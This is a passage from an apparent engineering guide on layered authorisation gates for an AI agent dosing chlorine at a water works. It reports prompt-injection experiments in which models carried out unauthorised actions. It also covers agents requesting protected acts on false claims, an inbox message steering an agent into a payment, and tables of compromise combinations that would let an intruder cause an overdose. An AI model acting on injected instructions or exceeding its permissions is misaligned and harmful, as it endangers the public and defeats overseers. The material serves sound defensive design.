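They then ran 240 attacks on two language models. Some used fixed wording, and in others a second copy of the model rewrote the malicious instruction after seeing the response.

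| Model | Wording of the attack | Attacks that produced an unauthorised action | Actions the gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a second copy | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a second copy | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The models differed greatly in how often they followed the malicious instructions, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals as a gate. Claude resisted most of the fixed attacks but accepted a substitute object in all ten attempts.

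The 109 rejections are less impressive than they look, because the gate compares fields by fixed rules and so rejects any wrong destination that the earlier software has represented correctly. Errors in the mission or in that representation are harder to catch. In an early run, the gate let the robot return to base because the mission didn't state that the battery had to be low. When Chepuri and Srivastava added that condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

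They call the results preliminary. The prototype processed descriptions of actions and wasn't connected to a robot or a full simulator. Their proofs assume that nobody compromises the gate, its clock or the signing keys, and that nobody can bypass the gate and send commands directly to the robot's controller.

That last assumption matters because Chepuri and Srivastava suggest running the gate as a program between the planner and the software that carries out actions, and another program with direct access to the motors could bypass it. They also warn that the controller must not fall back on the model's raw commands if the gate crashes. A robot builder could enforce both conditions more strongly by running the gate on a separate processor and giving it an actuator key that the motor controllers check. The gate could control the motors' safe torque off (STO) inputs, so that the motors would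 produce no torque until the gate accepted the action.

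## Working out what someone with only some of the conditions can do

Someone who attacks the large pump will probably have only some of its four conditions. A thief may have copied two signing keys without ever entering the pump room, and the technician who turns the key switch can't sign an order. To find out what each could do, the designer lists every combination of conditions. Each condition is either held or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Only the combination with all four conditions starts the pump by the intended path.

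### What each condition gives its holder

The designer first has to define what counts as holding a condition. At the water works, a person holds the signature if they can put two valid staff signatures on an order of their choice, so someone with only one stolen staff key does not hold it. They hold the route if they control the permit server, the key switch if they can turn it on, and the code if they control the sealed module or have a copy of its key.

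| Condition | What the holder can read | How the holder can delay or block a dose | What the holder can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Orders that reach the two signing devices | Refuse to sign, since the third signer can't act alone | A harmful order that stays valid until it expires |
| Network route | The open orders in the works' log | Keep the route shut | Tests of the controller's software for flaws |
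| Key switch | The display on the pump's cabinet | Leave the key off | A powered motor, hours before any command |
| Authentication code | Each dose on the module's screen | Withhold the code | Nothing without a copy of the key, because the controller's challenge changes every time |

Anyone who controls one gate can block a high dose, so each extra gate makes misuse harder but also makes obstruction easier. A thief who has only copies of the keys can't block one, because the staff can still sign with the originals.

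### The sixteen combinations

Someone who meets several conditions can do everything the rows above list for each one, so the next table shows only how far an attempt to start the pump would get.

The last column adds a maintenance port, which lets a technician test the pump without using the network. In test mode the controller doesn't require a signed order, but it still checks the authentication code, and the motor still needs power.

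| Conditions held | Where the attempt ends | Pump starts by the intended path | Pump starts through the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The staff can refuse the request | No | No |
| Signature | The order can't reach the controller | No | No |
| Route | The controller discards the command | No | No |
| Key switch | The motor has power but no command | No | No |
| Code | The challenge can't get out of the controller | No | No |
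| Signature, route | The order arrives without a code | No | No |
| Signature, key switch | The order can't reach the controller | No | No |
| Signature, code | The challenge can't get out of the controller | No | No |
| Route, key switch | Only the controller's software still blocks the pump | No | No |
| Route, code | The controller has no order to carry out | No | No |
| Key switch, code | The command can't reach the controller | No | **Yes** |
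| Signature, route, key switch | The operator hasn't confirmed the dose | No | No |
| Signature, route, code | The starter closes, but the motor has no power | No | No |
| Signature, key switch, code | The holder waits for staff to open the route | No | **Yes** |
| Route, key switch, code | The controller has no order to carry out | No | **Yes** |
| All four | The pump delivers the overdose | Yes | Yes |

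The port changes three rows, so four combinations now start the pump instead of one. The key switch and the code are now a minimal cut set of two, although the signature and the permit still work on their own path. Reaching the port adds little difficulty, since anyone who can turn the key is already in the pump room. The works could require a signed order for test mode, or have a separate timer cut the motor's power after a few seconds of testing.

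Two other rows need attention even without the port. An intruder who has the route and the key switch needs only one flaw in the controller's software, because that software checks both the signature and the code. An intruder who has everything except the key switch can leave the starter closed, and the pump would then start when a technician next turned the key, perhaps days later and for an unrelated reason. To prevent this, the controller should open the starter if the motor draws no current within a few seconds.

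### Partial compromise of a software index

Published designs for the Python Package Index, from which programmers install Python software, include tables of this kind. In the more elaborate design, PEP 480, developers sign their own packages, a "snapshot" key signs the list of current versions, and a "timestamp" key confirms that the list is the latest.

A thief with only the timestamp key can't distribute malicious software but can keep users on an old version, which may have a known flaw, until some of the other signed information expires. The snapshot key alone gives the thief nothing. With both keys, the thief can also show users a mixture of versions that never belonged together. To distribute a malicious update, the thief needs both keys, a key that signs packages, and the ability to intercept users' downloads. A thief with enough root keys, which are used to authorize all the others,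 can carry out all of these attacks without any other keys.

The conditions in these rows lead to different harms, and recording only yes or no for "malicious update" would leave out the attack that keeps users on old versions. The root keys also show why permission to change a gate's settings needs its own row.

Python's *PEP 458* describes a simpler version and recommends keeping the snapshot, timestamp and automatic package-signing keys together. Its table lists them as one item because a thief who gets one of them also gets the others.

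### Holding the conditions at the same time

The pump starts only if all the conditions are present together, so it helps to limit how long a stolen one lasts. Suppose an intruder obtains each of n conditions once in a 360-day year, on unrelated random days, and keeps each for w days. The chance of holding them all at some moment is

n × (w ÷ 360)ⁿ⁻¹

as long as w is no more than half the year. With four conditions that each last 30 days, this is 4 × (1/12)³, or about one in 430. If each lasts one day, it falls to about one in 12 million.

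Intruders who plan ahead do much better than this, because they can collect the long-lasting conditions first and the short-lived ones last. Gates differ in what an intruder can store.

| Condition | What an intruder can store | What makes it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A signed order, or copies of two staff keys | The order's expiry, or new staff keys |
| Network route | The permit server's administrator password | A new password |
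| Key switch | A duplicate key, or a wire across the contacts | A new lock, or an inspection |
| Authentication code | A copy of the actuator key | A new key in both the module and the controller |

A five-minute permit limits the last step of an attack to five minutes, but it doesn't limit the preparation, which can take years. An intruder who has copies of the staff keys and the actuator key, and who controls the agent's interface, can wait for a genuine dose, when the staff open the other two gates themselves.

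Replacing keys regularly limits this kind of storage. With an ordinary split key, an intruder can steal the supervisor's share, steal the chemist's three years later, and still combine them. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed renewing the shares periodically without changing the secret. In the earlier example on a 13-hour clock, the secret was 7 and the shares were 11, 2 and 6. To renew them, the holders add points from a random line through zero, here 5, 10 and 2, to get new shares of 3, 12 and 8. An intruder who combines the chemist's old 2 with the engineer's new 8 gets 3 instead of 7.

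With weekly renewal, the intruder has to obtain two shares in the same week. This protection fails if the holders keep old shares in backups, or if the intruder stays inside a holder's computer and collects each new share as it arrives. If the staff have separate keys instead of shares, the works replaces the keys. The controller should then reject orders signed with the old keys, because an order with a distant expiry date would otherwise remain valid after the change.

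### What a signer threshold limits

The table of combinations shows what people could make the pump do, but not what an AI agent will ask for. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They distinguish who can pass messages to whom, which groups of signers can authorise an act, and which agents can request that act from a tool that may or may not check the authorisation.

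In one example, an agent is told that a $100 expense has been approved and decides whether to request the payment. Each task has two versions, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. The messages are identical in both, so the agent can't tell which version it has. It can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing.

Zhu and colleagues call the size of the smallest group of signers who can authorise an act its *authority cut*. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two under a 2-of-3 rule. If fewer signers than the cut are compromised, they can't construct a valid proof of a false claim. This assumes that each signer controls their own key and that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims.

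One experiment varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers. For the two models that passed its validity checks, the table shows the share of false claims on which each requested the protected act.

| Model | Signing rule | Authority cut | No compromised signer | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One signer | 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two required signers | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
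| Claude Sonnet 5 | Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | One signer | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two required signers | 2 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Nemotron made 40% to 50% of the possible false requests when nobody had compromised a signer and no valid proof of the claim could exist. The threshold limited which proofs anyone could construct, but not what the model proposed. Claude's requests followed the threshold, but under the 2 of 3 rule it requested the act in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true, so it was nearly useless in that setting.

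In a separate experiment with 48 tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave four models invalid proofs and put a fixed software check in front of the tool. GPT-5.4 requested the act in 0.8% of cases, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because, as they point out, the check is designed to reject every invalid proof. After 257 refusals, they gave the models an up-to-date record of the true state, and the models then chose a safe action in every response.

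The check can't detect a false claim that carries enough genuine signatures. In one test, the tool acted on no false claims below the threshold and on all of them at the threshold. The test included only Llama because Claude and Nemotron had failed the behavioural checks for entry, so it demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often models in general would fail this way.

Genuine credentials can also make a model less cautious. In another experiment, a signed delegation of authority made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to make a request when the claim was false, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more likely. Requests rose by similar amounts when the claim was true, so the models had become more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A later test showed the source's identity without delegating any authority. This had no such effect on Claude,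 and it reduced Nemotron's rate of requests on false claims from 50% to zero.

The tasks were artificial, so these rates don't predict how often real agents would make such requests. The works should log the agent's refused requests as well as the doses, because an agent that keeps requesting doses without valid orders has something wrong with it, even if the gates stop every request.

### Harm within the permitted range

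The agent needs none of the four conditions for doses up to 2 milligrams per litre. It could keep the small pump at that maximum for months, or turn the dose down to zero overnight and send untreated water to people's homes. Its permission covers both actions, so the gates on the large pump can't prevent either.

Data leaks raise the same difficulty. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission system which ignores content and quantity can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Such a system allows a permitted email whether the agent has written a greeting or copied out a customer list.

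Cumulative limits further restrict what the agent can do. If the works normally uses 24 kilograms of chlorine a day, it could let the agent use up to 30. At the small pump's maximum of 2 kilograms an hour, the agent would reach the limit after 15 hours. Stopping the chlorine then would be worse than the excess, so the controller should switch to a fixed normal dose and call the staff. The controller also needs to enforce a minimum. The agent could still use a quarter more chlorine than normal every day, but the works can set limits so that this does little harm.

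A spending limit based on a running total also has to hold when requests arrive simultaneously. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily budget. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. The system checks each request against the 9 credits already spent and allows both, so the team spends 11. The same thing can happen when a person takes an hour to approve a request and other spending uses up the budget in the meantime.

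The remedy is to reserve the amount in the same step as the check, or to check again just before the act. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves capacity against both the single-transaction limit and the total before it issues a single-use credential. In a scripted purchasing workflow with no language model, Peng and Wu's prototype prevented the stale approvals that simpler systems missed.

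### Small acts that add up to a forbidden one

Quantities are easy to add up, but some harmful sequences consist of different acts, or of acts whose effects multiply. Suppose the agent may correct the chlorine sensor by up to 2% at a time, because sensors drift. After 35 downward corrections of 2%, each of them permitted, the sensor shows about half the true concentration (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), which nobody would have approved.

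A rule based only on the current request can't prevent this. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may change either a piece of software or the destination of users' traffic, but must not send users to unreviewed software. Each change is acceptable alone, but once the agent has made one, the gate has to refuse the other until someone has reviewed the software. The second request is the same whether the earlier actions make it safe or unsafe, so a list of allowed acts with no record of those actions must either allow it in both cases or refuse it in both.

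Under *stateful authorisation*, what someone may do depends on what has already happened. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), an agent must first read the account's transactions, and may then send money only to people, and only in amounts, that appear in the past week's list. At the works, the controller could add up all sensor corrections since the last laboratory test and require a chemist's signature once the total exceeds 5%. *Sapien* also acknowledges a gap that tracking past events can't close, since no exact rule can decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

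Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for sequences of this kind in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable. The monitor records what each file was made from, without relying on the agent's account, so it connects the attachment to the raw rows.

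With two small language models, the monitor reduced the harmful acts carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks and from 58 to 7 in another 120. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. In a separate test of violations that showed only in the history, the full monitor detected 69 of 80, and a version without the history detected 16. When some records were missing, the full monitor detected only 51 of the 80, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7% because the monitor blocked any action it couldn't assess.

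### Requests that mislead the approvers

The faulty sensor can open all four gates without anyone stealing a key. The supervisor and the chemist see the same low reading as the agent, so they sign the higher dose, and the other gates then open as designed.

This is a form of the confused deputy problem, which Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

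Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed that the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not then have made the compiler write to it.

AI agents make the problem harder to contain because the misleading request can arrive inside material they were asked to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent for a summary of invoices and a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that it was only asked to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the inbox message caused the request. *Risks and Controls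 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that language models are particularly susceptible because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

Replacing keys doesn't help, since nobody has stolen one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore lists the confused deputy separately from the theft and reuse of credentials. Capabilities would help if the agent were using someone else's authority over a file, but the staff at the works have the authority to order a high dose. They lack accurate information about the water, so they need evidence that reaches them independently of the agent. Their devices could show readings from a second sensor that the agent can't adjust, and indicate when a reading is missing.

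Hossain and colleagues tested how much people benefit from better evidence when judging agents' requests. They showed the requests to 80 volunteers, assigning 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the act | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
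| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the act's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The two screens performed the same when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests on each. The volunteers expected frequent trouble, whereas a chemist who sees one harmful order in a career may be less alert.

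Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. If two approvers made mistakes independently at that rate, both would approve about 6% of them. But two people who read the same screen tend to make the same mistake, as the signers at Bybit did. At the works, the chemist could instead test a water sample by hand before reading the agent's explanation, while the supervisor checks the sensor's record of corrections.

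## Testing for shared causes that defeat several gates at once

Gates can share weaknesses, much as two people who read the same misleading screen tend to approve the same harmful order. One administrator may be able to reset several of the water works' gates (the signature, permit, key switch and authentication code), or several may contain the same faulty software, even though they look separate on a drawing. A fault tree reveals this kind of common-cause failure only if the analyst knows that the shared cause belongs in several branches.

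### The dependency table

A dependency table helps the analyst find those shared things. It has a row for each gate and a column for each kind of thing the gates rely on. Suppose the works fills in its first table a year after installing the gates.

| Gate | Administrators | Identity provider | Software libraries | Build system | Power | Clock | Supplier | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
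| Signature | IT team | Staff login | Library L | Controller maker's | Works' supply | Time server | Controller maker | Signing devices charge in the control room |
| Network route | IT team | Staff login | Library L | Firewall maker's | Works' supply | Time server | Firewall maker | Permit server's console is in the control room |
| Key switch | None | None | None | None | Works' supply | None | Lock maker | Spare key hangs in the control room |
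| Authentication code | Controls engineers | None | Library L | Controller maker's | Works' supply | None | Controller maker | Module is in the control room |

An *identity provider* is the service that checks passwords and tells other systems who has logged in. A *software library* is ready-made code that programmers include in their own products. Library L, for example, decodes incoming network messages. A *build system* turns source code into finished software, and anyone who controls it can add instructions that aren't in the source code.

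Two columns have the same entry in every row. One is the location column, where every entry is the control room. Someone alone there at night could sign an order on two unlocked devices, open the route from the console, confirm the dose on the module and take the spare key to the pump room. The control room is therefore a single point of failure, even though the four gates work in different ways. The works can fix this cheaply by locking the spare key in another building and having the supervisor and the chemist carry their devices.

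The shared power supply is less dangerous because the pump's motor also stops when the supply fails. A power cut therefore can't cause an overdose, though it does leave the works unable to give a high dose. For each shared entry, the designer should ask what happens if an intruder controls it and what happens if it stops working. An intruder who sets the time server back can revive expired orders, but stopping the server only keeps the pump off.

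Columns that only some of the gates share also weaken the design. The designer measures this by finding the smallest number of entries that together touch every row. Once the works has dealt with the control room, that number is two. A flaw in Library L could let an intruder take over the firewall, the controller and the module, and a copied key would turn on the power. The works has four gates but only two barriers against this intruder, and a catastrophic act should have three. Using a different library in the firewall would raise the number to three.

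Different entries can also share a cause one level down. "IT team" and "controls engineers" are different people, but both may reset their passwords through the same help desk. The controller's maker and the firewall's maker may rent servers from the same cloud company. So the designer should ask what each entry relies on, and keep asking until the answers are things the works is willing to trust.

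People usually fill in a table like this from memory, so the works should test it. With the chlorine disconnected, a tester gets everything that one entry, such as an IT administrator's account, controls and tries to open each gate. To test the clock, an engineer can set the time server back an hour and see which gates accept an expired document. If a test affects a gate that the table lists as unaffected, the table is wrong.

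### Relays released by one timer

The dependency table generalises a rule that the works' designer has already met. NASA counts several inhibits released by one timer as one inhibit. Three relays may come from different factories and pass separate tests, but if the timer they share runs fast, it releases all of them early. NASA's station document separately requires redundant safety-critical circuits to be kept apart.

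Adding a second timer helps only if a single fault can't make both fail. Two timers that start from the same switch or use the same clock can both fail if that switch or clock does.

The engineer's script for wet nights would act as such a timer, and so could a program that schedules planned high doses. The script signs automatically, while the scheduling program prompts staff who have come to trust it and comply. If someone enters the wrong date, all three gates (the signature, the route and the key switch) open on a night when the water needs no extra chlorine. Unlike a relay, the staff can still refuse, but they count as separate gates only if each person checks that the dose is needed without relying on the schedule.

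### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose each of four gates has a 1% chance of failing to block a harmful command. If the gates fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each gate's failures come from one shared cause, which defeats all the gates together. The shared cause has a chance of 0.001, and no number of gates reduces it. Each gate also has a chance of 0.009 of failing for reasons of its own. With n gates, the chance that all of them fail is about

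βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

where p is one gate's chance of failure and β (beta) is the fraction of its failures that come from the shared cause. Here p is 0.01 and β is 0.1.

| Number of gates | All fail, with no shared cause | All fail, with a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001081 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.001000 |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.001000 |

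With four gates, the shared cause makes a total failure a hundred thousand times more likely. The second gate provides nearly all the benefit, and a fifth gate with the same dependency would barely change the result. Halving β would halve the chance of total failure, so after the second gate the works gains more from separating its existing gates than from buying another.

Reliability engineers call this the *beta-factor model*. It began in the nuclear industry in the 1970s, and IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, describes a version in an annex of guidance. Engineers estimate β by scoring the system on a checklist of measures such as separating the channels' cables, using different technologies, training maintenance staff and controlling heat and damp. A higher score gives a lower β. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for logic equipment such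 as controllers, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves.

The 2010 edition also reduces β when there are more channels, because an event that disables two devices may leave a third working. Where any one channel is enough to keep the system safe, it multiplies β by 0.3 for four channels and by 0.2 for five. With a starting β of 10%, the works' total would be about 0.0003 with four gates and 0.0002 with five. Both are lower than the simple model's figure, but still tens of thousands of times higher than the figure for four independent gates.

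The checklist's points rest largely on engineers' judgement, because common-cause failures are too rare at a single plant to count reliably. In 2015 the Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed maintenance records from oil and gas facilities and derived β values that were mostly above 10%. A low β from a well-filled checklist may therefore be optimistic even for the equipment the method was designed for.

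### Why attackers need a different calculation

The model suits parts that wear out. Relays from one factory fail at a fairly steady rate, and a bad batch or a flooded cabinet causes some share of the failures. Engineers can estimate that share by tracking enough relays for enough years. The annex covers hardware faults but not mistakes in software design, which aren't random because the same input triggers the same mistake every time.

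Intruders deliberately look for shared causes of failure. An administrator account that controls three gates may play a part in only a tiny fraction of past failures but in nearly every successful attack. An intruder can also keep the access gained at one gate and use it to study the next from the inside. The first success is also evidence of the intruder's skill, because a person who has copied two staff keys is more capable than the average person who tries.

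*Conditional probabilities* allow for this. The designer estimates the chance of defeating the first gate, then the chance of defeating the second given that the first has fallen, and so on. At the works, the estimates for one year might be:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier successes | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Get two staff signatures on a false order | 0.01 | The signers carry their own devices |
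| Open the network route | 0.5 | The same IT team manages the permit server |
| Get the authentication code | 0.5 | The module contains the same library as the controller |
| Turn on the key switch | 0.1 | Somebody has to enter the pump room |

The product is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or one chance in 4,000 a year. That is 25,000 times the figure for four independent gates. Both calculations start with 0.01, so the whole difference comes from how much each success helps with the next gate.

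The beta-factor model is a special case with built-in estimates. In the earlier example, if one gate has failed, the chance that a second has also failed is 0.11. If two have failed, the chance that a third has failed is 0.93, and if three have failed, the fourth almost certainly has too. When the threat is an intruder, the designer has to supply these numbers from knowledge of the gates.

### How far to trust the result

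Nobody has measured the two values of 0.5. If both were 0.2, the total would be 0.00004, and if both were 0.9, it would be 0.00081. Either is defensible, so the total is uncertain by a factor of about twenty, not counting any uncertainty in the first and last steps.

The works' own history can't show how likely an incident is. Ten years without one are statistically compatible with a yearly chance as high as one in four. Confirming a yearly chance of one in 4,000 would take thousands of similar works, or thousands of years, and the intruders and their tools would have changed long before then.

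One simple check is to estimate the same total in a different order. A second estimator might start with the key switch (0.05), then estimate the route (0.1), the code (0.2) and the signatures (0.01), each time assuming the intruder has already defeated the earlier gates. The product is 0.00001. Both calculations estimate the chance that one intruder defeats all four gates in a year, so the 25-fold gap between them means that at least one estimate is wrong. The second estimator probably forgot that the signing devices are easier to attack for someone who already controls the permit server and the module.

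These numbers are more useful for comparing changes than for predicting attacks. If a separate team managed the permit server and the chance of defeating that step fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the total would fall to 0.00005. If instead a fifth gate were added, and an intruder who had defeated the other four got past it nine times in ten, the total would fall only to 0.000225. The separate team is the better change for any plausible values of the other estimates, since they multiply both totals equally. A supplier who claims that "one in a hundred million" measures a system's security should be able to show why defeating one gate doesn't make the next easier to defeat.

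### Whether different products fail differently

An obvious way to remove shared causes is to buy each gate from a different supplier. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the reasoning behind this. Some engineers had proposed that separate teams write programs from the same specification, with a majority vote deciding the output. They argued that teams working apart would make independent mistakes, which would rarely coincide.

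Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write their own versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar readings, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs made no mistakes, and 23 were right at least 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

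The protection from two gates in series depends on how often both fail on the same input. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a random pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together on less than one input in a million. Adding the second program therefore made failure about fifty times rarer, which is well worth having, but multiplying the individual failure rates would have predicted an improvement of nearly two thousand times.

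Some of the students had made the same mistake. Others had made different mistakes in the parts of the problem that were hard for everyone, so their programs failed on the same inputs. The experiment used students and one small program, so its numbers don't transfer to commercial equipment. But it refutes the assumption that separate authors make independent errors, and a buyer who relies on that assumption for a particular pair of products needs some evidence.

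The works could run into the same difficulty with its expiry times. Suppose it orders a signature checker from one company and a permit server from another, and gives both the same specification, which requires times in the form "01:40". On the autumn night when the clocks go back, 01:40 comes twice. If both teams overlook this, both products could accept a document for an hour after it should have expired. The products would share this fault even though neither team had seen the other's code, because the fault comes from the specification.

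Buying a different kind of gate gives more protection than buying a different brand. The key switch, for example, can't misread an expiry time because it doesn't read the order. Two brands, however, may be built on the same free software library. The works should ask each supplier for a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components inside a product, and use these lists to fill in the libraries column. Either way, staff have to learn and update two products instead of one, and a gate that nobody knows well is easier to set up wrongly.

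### Several signers under one owner

Cryptocurrency thefts are unusually clear examples of shared causes, because many of the systems publish their signing rules and anyone can see the transactions on a public blockchain. We can't tell from these cases how often a quorum works, because attempts that fail at the second signer are rarely reported.

In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million from the Ronin bridge, which moved money between Ethereum and a blockchain built for a video game. Any five of the bridge's nine *validators*, computers that confirm transactions, could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the game's maker, ran four of them. In November 2021, to cope with a rush of users, it also got permission to sign for a fifth, which belonged to a separate organisation called the Axie DAO. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. According to Sky Mavis, intruders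 who had broken into its systems used its four validators and the leftover permission to get all five signatures.

Even without that permission, Sky Mavis would have been only one signature short of the threshold. A dependency table for the bridge would have listed the company as administrator in four of its nine rows, or five if the table was up to date. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold from five to eight, so signers outside the company had to take part.

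Storing several keys in one place can also defeat a quorum. Humanity Protocol, a blockchain identity project, lost $36 million after malware infected one developer's machine. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports that the machine held backups of seven private keys, which someone had inadvertently copied there during the project's launch. According to LeoDex's *Humanity Protocol's $36M Exploit*, the keys controlled the project's bridges under rules that required several signatures, and different people should have held them on different devices. A list of key holders wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the machine was nobody's official signing device. The works can find such copies only by searching its computers and backups for keys.

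The bridge involved in the April 2026 loss at KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens against deposited ether, relied on a single verifier rather than a quorum. A verifier must confirm an event on one blockchain before the bridge releases the matching money on another. With only one verifier, anyone who controls or deceives it can get money released for an event that never happened. A dependency table for this step would have had one row, so every column would have been a single point of failure, however carefully the operator ran the verifier.

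### One library behind a hundred signers

Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, had a far larger quorum. According to Molly White, who publishes a chronicle of cryptocurrency losses, it split its key among 150 validators, needed 100 of them to sign, and replaced the key every three days. If each validator had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being under an intruder's control during those three days, the chance of losing 100 of them would be less than 1 in 10^150.

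In November 2026 Chainflip lost about $12.6 million through transactions carrying valid signatures that its network had not produced. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* relays the company's report. On 20 November somebody registered a new validator with the minimum deposit. It never joined the signing group, but existing validators accepted connections from it because candidates must communicate with the network before joining. Chainflip believes the attacker used these connections to exploit a memory flaw in a third-party networking library, run code on the validators' machines and copy their key shares. The first bitcoin left Chainflip less than 20 hours after the registration. The company is still investigating and has not yet confirmed some of the steps.

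If that account is right, the attacker had to reach many machines, as the threshold required, but one method could work on all of them because each ran the same library and accepted connections from the same stranger. Fifty more validators running the same software would all have had the same flaw. Replacing the key every three days would have stopped an attacker who collected shares over months, but not this one, who needed less than a day.

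The same stolen key also undermined the recovery, because it still controlled part of the money after Chainflip put new keys into use by 08:21 on the day of the theft. At 11:24 the attacker used it to take another 10.48 bitcoin that remained in the Bitcoin vault.

A flaw in the method of splitting a key can be worse still, since it may let one dishonest member defeat the threshold. THORChain, another exchange service, says an attacker joined its network as an ordinary validator and planted a flaw in that validator's key material. By THORChain's account, this was the first step of a four-step attack that compromised the signing of one vault. Blockworks explains that in this type of attack, the faulty key material makes some signing sessions fail and others succeed, and over enough sessions that pattern reveals the full key, even if every other member follows the protocol.

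Researchers had published this class of attack, and fixes had existed for nearly three years, but THORChain's library didn't include them. The analyst Banteg, who reproduced parts of the attack, cautioned that his work doesn't prove a complete attack on a live group of signers or establish what happened in the theft. THORChain had already chosen a newer signing scheme and hired a company in November 2025 to adapt it, but kept using the old one in the meantime. A buyer's dependency table therefore needs to include each library's version and any published flaw that the supplier hasn't fixed, as well as the library's name.

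Even people who have never met can share a supplier. In a series of thefts in the summer of 2026 that Fortune (2026) links to Coldcard, a hardware device for holding Bitcoin keys, thieves emptied about 500 wallets in 25 minutes. Those wallets needed only one signature each, so no quorum failed. But the speed shows that separate ownership may offer little protection when the owners have bought the same product. If the supervisor and the chemist carried the same model of signing device, a flaw in that model could let an attacker produce both signatures in one night.

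### One service that can ask every signer

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what was probably the largest theft of its kind. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports, based on the exchange's initial findings, that the wallets used multi-party computation, a family of methods that includes threshold signing and spreads control of a key among several parties.

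The thieves seem not to have needed the shares. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that they took over engineers' computers, partly through an internal AI tool. On one they found a token that let its holder install programs in Binance's systems. They used stolen credentials to install one, and Binance's preliminary findings indicate that they then gained access to the internal service that signs wallet transactions. Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) adds that Binance has seen no evidence of leaked private keys. The analytics firm TRM Labs found valid signatures on several blockchains within about half an hour, which it took as a sign that the signing infrastructure was compromised.

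The most likely explanation is that the parties who held the key signed whatever the service sent them, so their number mattered little. Binance is still investigating, and its later findings may change this explanation.

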